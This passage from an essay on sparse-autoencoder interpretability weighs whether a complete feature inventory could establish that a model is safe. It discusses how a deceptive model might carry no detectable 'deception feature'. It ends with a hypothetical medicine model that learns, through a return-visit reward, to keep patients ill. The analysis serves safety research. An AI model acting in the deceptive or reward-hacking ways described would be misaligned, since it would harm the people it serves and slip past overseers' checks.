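Another case involves objects that are blue or red and square or round. Later layers read colour and shape separately, so the model has four features, two of which are active for each object. An SAE with four latents could learn these features, or it could learn "blue square", "red square", "blue circle" and "red circle", with only one active at a time. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the activation for a blue square has length √2. The combined latent therefore adds about 1.41λ to the sparsity penalty, while the two separate latents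 add 2λ. Both dictionaries have the same size and reconstruct perfectly, so training favours the combined latents, even though the model uses colour and shape separately.

The post's last case concerns how neurons approximate functions. Suppose ten neurons together compute x², and the next layer reads only the weighted sum of their outputs that approximates x². The ten outputs also vary in other ways as x changes, and a dictionary will describe that variation too, although nothing downstream depends on it. In a layer that computes thousands of such functions with shared neurons, these extra latents would tend to be active on the right topics, so people could give them plausible labels without noticing that later layers don't use them.

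These constructed examples don't show how common the problem is. One of the writers of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* agreed in the post's comments that the argument is not conclusive. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the effects of the latents for California and the Lakers depended on the question, which would be surprising if the latents only described the data. But Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide random layer represents every pairwise AND, which gives the worry a firm theoretical basis.

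Apollo's remedies are to use information from several layers, to use the weights, or to guess the form of the computation in advance. A reader of the post replied that the weights are not sufficient either, because even someone who knows exactly how a classifier separates A from B can't judge its safety without looking at the data to find out what A and B are.

### What larger dictionaries add and break up

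If a model's features formed a fixed list, a larger dictionary should add the missing features without changing the others. Leask and colleagues tested this by looking for "canonical units", which are unique, complete and atomic (not made of smaller units).

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compares dictionaries of different sizes by adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the sum now counts it twice, but the latent can still replace the similar latents in the smaller SAE. Latents whose directions had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with everything in the smaller dictionary mostly improved the reconstruction.

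One SAE had 1,536 latents, and 657 of them had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768. When one of the 657, which responded to the phrase "make sure", was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE's list of features was therefore incomplete. This is fairly encouraging for anyone who hopes to complete the list by scaling, since the 657 new latents account for most of the 768 that the larger SAE added.

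The test of atomicity was less encouraging. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with only 2,304 entries, on the 49,152 directions of a large SAE. It described each direction as a sum of four entries on average. The direction for Albert Einstein became a mixture of science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries.

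This shows that large dictionaries contain entries that can be broken into parts, but not that the model builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. The second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and whatever distinguishes Einstein from another famous German scientist may lie in the other 45 per cent. Related features can also overlap because they occur in similar texts, as the months do in Prieto and colleagues' network. A feature for Einstein could overlap heavily with a feature for science and still be a separate unit. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist. They studied two models, and none of their dictionaries was as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. They recommend choosing the dictionary size that suits the task.

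### Same data, different list

Researchers choose a dictionary's size deliberately, but the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights, should not matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP in Pythia 160M. The SAEs processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their seed.

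The latents in an SAE have no fixed order, so the researchers first had to pair the latents of one SAE with those of the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent a different partner so that the total similarity is as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Only 42 per cent of latents met both conditions. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

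Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in each SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The nine dictionaries therefore contained roughly 103,000 latents that appeared only once, over three times as many as one dictionary holds in total. Some of these were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1, although its similarity to the latent it was matched with in the other SAE was just 0.10.

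These figures depend considerably on the training method. Agreement between runs was lower for dictionaries that were larger or had more active latents, and higher when training lasted longer. SAEs with a ReLU and an activity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries had found that over 90 per cent of latents recurred. But agreement between runs does not prove that a dictionary is correct. The six-latent dictionary for three features in a plane could appear in every run, because the loss favours it, and half of its entries would still be combinations.

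A similarity of 0.7 is also a lenient standard for finding entries that do the same job. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested directly whether matched entries do so in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution from the activations, recorded how the model's output changed, and did the same with its partner from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, between 12 and 70 per cent of 2,560 pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners or used an SAE with random directions.

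The difference between two latents' contributions at their own layer, relative to the size of the first, follows a simple formula:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine similarity of the directions, ρ measures how well their activation values match across tokens, and r is the ratio of the sizes of those values. If c is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even when both latents are active on the same tokens. That is about twice Li's limit of 0.25, so two latents can count as the same entry by the usual rule and still not be interchangeable. Li found that applying the 0.25 limit at the layer correctly predicted the result at the output for at least 98.7 per cent of pairs on the first set of test images. The experiment covers only image models, with SAEs trained on 4,000 images.

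### Unstable entries in a stable region

SAEs trained with different seeds might learn different latents because some latents are noise, or because there are several equally good ways to describe the same thing. To find out, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

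About 52 per cent of the latents were stable, recurring in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, recurring in at most 5 per cent. The unstable latents were active less often (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones) and more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones.

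The unstable directions were concentrated in a region of activation space that was largely the same across seeds, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked about as well on another. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run finds different axes within the same subspace, as two teams could with the weekday plane. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had directions of their own and 20 shared a plane. The SAEs found the 80 almost every time, but latents for the other 20 recurred in only about a quarter of the runs.

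In GPT-2, though, the shared region has more than 450 dimensions by the paper's measure, about 60 per cent as many as the whole space. A random subspace of that size would already capture about 60 per cent of the variance of directions spread evenly over the whole space. The classifier's success is therefore better evidence for a common region than the overlap alone. Knowing the region would also be of limited use for compiling an inventory, because one would still have to describe what happens in 450 dimensions without a preferred set of axes.

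As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off at about 8 per cent. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs need much less data to reconstruct well than to learn a stable set of latents. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, keeping the number of training steps the same. For Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs trained on less data all preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference. But in a BatchTopK dictionary with about 16,000 latents, the share that matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's rule was 2 per cent at 5 million tokens, 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million. In a larger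 ReLU dictionary, the share rose from 28 to 47 per cent.

More data therefore does help, and a team that stopped training when the reconstruction looked good would stop far too early for an inventory. The matches may overstate how well the smaller runs did. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights.

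The choice of SAE matters at least as much. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, a TopK SAE and a JumpReLU SAE (which learns a separate threshold for each latent) both explained 90 per cent of the variance, but 12 per cent of the TopK latents were unstable, compared with 4 per cent of the JumpReLU latents. The researchers also pooled the directions from many runs, kept the ones that recurred most, and trained briefly from there. The resulting dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable entries. A more stable list is therefore possible, but the entries that drop out may still matter, because a rare feature could be important even if its average effect on prediction is small.

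### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues accept that dictionaries vary but deny that this is evidence against a settled list. Besides their uniqueness theorem for sparse single directions, they prove a "recovery principle" that explains why actual dictionaries differ. A dictionary too small to hold every feature will recover the most common ones, and which features are common depends on the training text.

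The condition for recovery is exact. Rank the features from most to least common, and let pᵢ be how often feature i is active. A nearly optimal dictionary with m entries recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × (pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + pₘ₊₃ + …)

where C is a constant and the sum covers all the features for which the dictionary has no room. If frequency falls as the square of the rank, the number of features that this guarantees grows only as the square root of m. A dictionary of 131,072 entries would be sure of about 360, leaving out the constant. Peng and colleagues recovered far more in simulations and think that the guarantee can be improved.

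The principle predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share their common features. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text, and 26 to 59 per cent of the directions in one SAE had a match in another. For principal components, the share was at most 15 per cent and usually close to zero, so similarities between the texts alone do not explain the overlap.

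Peng and colleagues also have an answer to the Einstein example. If a dictionary has too few entries, or too few may be active at once, it merges features that often occur together into what they call a molecule. A small dictionary might have one entry for pets, a medium one might have "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and a large one would have separate entries for pet, dog and cat. In their data, latents for words that begin with the same letter had a median similarity of 0.14 in a dictionary of about 32,000 entries and 0.01 in one of about 131,000, though the larger dictionary also allowed twice as many active latents. When they gave small dictionaries as many active latents as the large ones, one clear case of feature splitting disappeared. Some of the disorder that Leask and colleagues found could therefore come from overly strict sparsity.

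This theory is the best available defence of a list of directions, and unlike most earlier versions of the hypothesis, it makes predictions that could have failed. Peng and colleagues studied text-embedding models and name residual streams as the natural next test. The disagreement between seeds in Pythia and Llama suggests that results in residual streams may be less tidy. The uniqueness theorem also assumes away the case that Gerasimov and colleagues describe, where many features share a small subspace. Even if the theory is right, a dictionary recovers features in order of frequency, so the rare ones that worry safety researchers come last.

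### The argument for enumerative safety, premise by premise

The argument from a complete list to a safe model has at least five premises:

1. Everything the model does, it does through features that it represents.
2. A dictionary can list all of these features.
3. People can find out what each entry stands for.
4. A dangerous behaviour would appear as a dangerous entry or a suspicious connection between entries.
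5. What the list shows on the texts used to build it also holds on every other input.

If all five are true and the inspection finds nothing, the model is safe.

Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, disputes the premise that behaviour always depends on represented features. His essay *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024) uses a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system represents something explicitly if one of its parts stands for it, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if it behaves accordingly without having such a part. Some knowledge has to be tacit, because a chess player who looked up a rule for how knights move would also need to know how to apply the rule. If applying each rule required another rule, the chain would never end.

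Smith's main example is AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because a very deep search finds better positions after A. Some variable records the choice, but no single item in the program represents the reason. Similarly, many animals behave as though they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but they do so through many separate habits, none of which represents that goal. If a model deceived people in this way, a search for a deception feature would not find one.

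The best reply is that tacit dispositions still consist of explicit steps. AlphaZero represents positions and evaluates them, so a list of those steps, with the rules for combining them, would predict that it chooses A. The reply works, but accepting it means giving up the simplest version of the proposal, since nobody could discover the disposition by inspecting the entries one at a time. Smith says he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. His argument shows that such dispositions are possible, but not how common they are. He later thought he should have been more confident in the essay and called the hypothesis wrong.

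Two findings count against the premise that a dictionary can list all the features. Dictionaries trained with different seeds or sizes differ in the features they contain, and an SAE splits curved features between many latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not an exhaustive list of what the model uses. A defender can answer with the recovery principle, or can replace single directions with subspaces where the directions are unstable. With either answer, the list is still incomplete for rare features.

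Smith points out that some variables may have no meaning outside the program. A counter that records how many times an internal procedure has run corresponds to nothing in the text, so researchers can't work out what it means from the texts that activate it. Nor does a good explanation show that an entry stands for something the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatically written descriptions of the latents could still score well, although few latents recurred between seeds. Researchers should check a handful of suspicious entries with interventions and across seeds, but checking every entry in a dictionary of 34 million, at one minute each, would take a person working 2,000 hours a year about 280 years. Other models would therefore have to do most of the checking.

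A model can be dangerous because of something it lacks, so the next premise, that danger shows up in the entries or their connections, can fail. A reader of Apollo's post asked how anyone would detect the absence of a concept or value that a model ought to have. One could draw up a second list of features that must be present and check for them. But this helps only with omissions that somebody has thought of, and enumeration was meant to reduce the reliance on what people think to look for.

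The final premise extends the result to all inputs. The Apollo post reports that the latents an SAE learns depend heavily on its training text, and Haiku's refusal of an oddly capitalised request showed how an unusual input can end up almost entirely in the error terms. A reasonable response is to measure the reconstruction error during use and treat an input with an unusually high error as one that the inventory does not cover. This check would not guarantee coverage, because it would miss inputs that the dictionary reconstructs well but on which the entries play a different role.

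### What a partial inventory can do

Ruling out a problem requires a much more complete list of features than finding one does. Smith himself makes this distinction, noting that a method that finds explicit representations may be perfectly useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour, whatever it misses.

Suppose an inventory contains 60 per cent of a model's features, about the share of London boroughs for which Templeton and colleagues found features, and that a hidden problem involves five features. If each is in the inventory independently with that probability, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 per cent. An auditor who notices one can look for the others with probes and interventions. If the problem involves a single feature, the chance is only 60 per cent, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the problem is absent. Assuming independence is optimistic because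 rare features are the most likely to be missing, and a rare problem may involve several of them.

Disagreement between seeds undermines an inventory meant as a guarantee, but it can help an auditor who is looking for leads, because each additional dictionary may contain latents that the others missed. A latent that appears in only 5 per cent of runs has a 40 per cent chance of appearing in at least one of ten dictionaries, and one that appears in a quarter of runs has a 94 per cent chance. Reaching 90 per cent for the rarer latent takes 45 dictionaries, which is practical for GPT-2 but probably not for a commercial model.

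Dictionaries of latents have helped researchers in two cases that did not require the dictionary to be complete. A latent for question marks led Smith and colleagues to a flaw in their training data that they had not been looking for, and Gurnee and colleagues used latents to find the mechanism for line breaks after probes had not helped. In both cases, the researchers got a hypothesis from the dictionary and confirmed it with another test. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, therefore goes too far when it claims that the whole field has failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave.

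### A model with only harmless features

A small hypothetical model recommends medicines using 1,000 one-dimensional features, one for each complaint and each with its own direction. When a complaint is present, the model adds the standard medicine for it to the recommendation, such as medicine P for headaches or medicine Q for insomnia. The dictionary has recovered every feature, and every label is correct. The list is enough to predict the model's output perfectly, because the model only adds up the recommendations.

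P and Q are each safe, but together they damage the liver. A patient who reports headaches and insomnia gets both.

An inspector reading the inventory would find 1,000 sensible entries. Looking for suspicious interactions between features would not help, since the model has none. The fault is that the model processes the two complaints separately and does not represent their combination, which is harmful to the patient.

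The inspector could check all 499,500 pairs of features. A model with 16 million features has about 128 trillion pairs. Checking a million combinations a second, a computer would need about four years for all the pairs and more than 20 million years for all combinations of three. The computer would also need some way to recognise harm.

A better method is to start from the harm. A pharmacist's table lists which medicines are dangerous together, and one can use the inventory to determine exactly whether any patient could receive both medicines in a dangerous pair. The inventory is valuable for this, but the safety check also requires the table, which studying the model's activations could not produce.

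Smith's argument also casts doubt on whether a model would have to represent injury in order to injure patients deliberately. This matters because a defender of enumerative safety could object that the harm in this example is accidental, while the proposal was meant to rule out deliberate harm. Suppose the developers train the model further and reward it whenever a patient comes back. Patients with liver damage come back often, so training strengthens the links from headaches to P and from insomnia to Q, until even mild complaints trigger them. The model now behaves as though it wanted to keep people ill, but its inventory has the same 1,000 entries as before.
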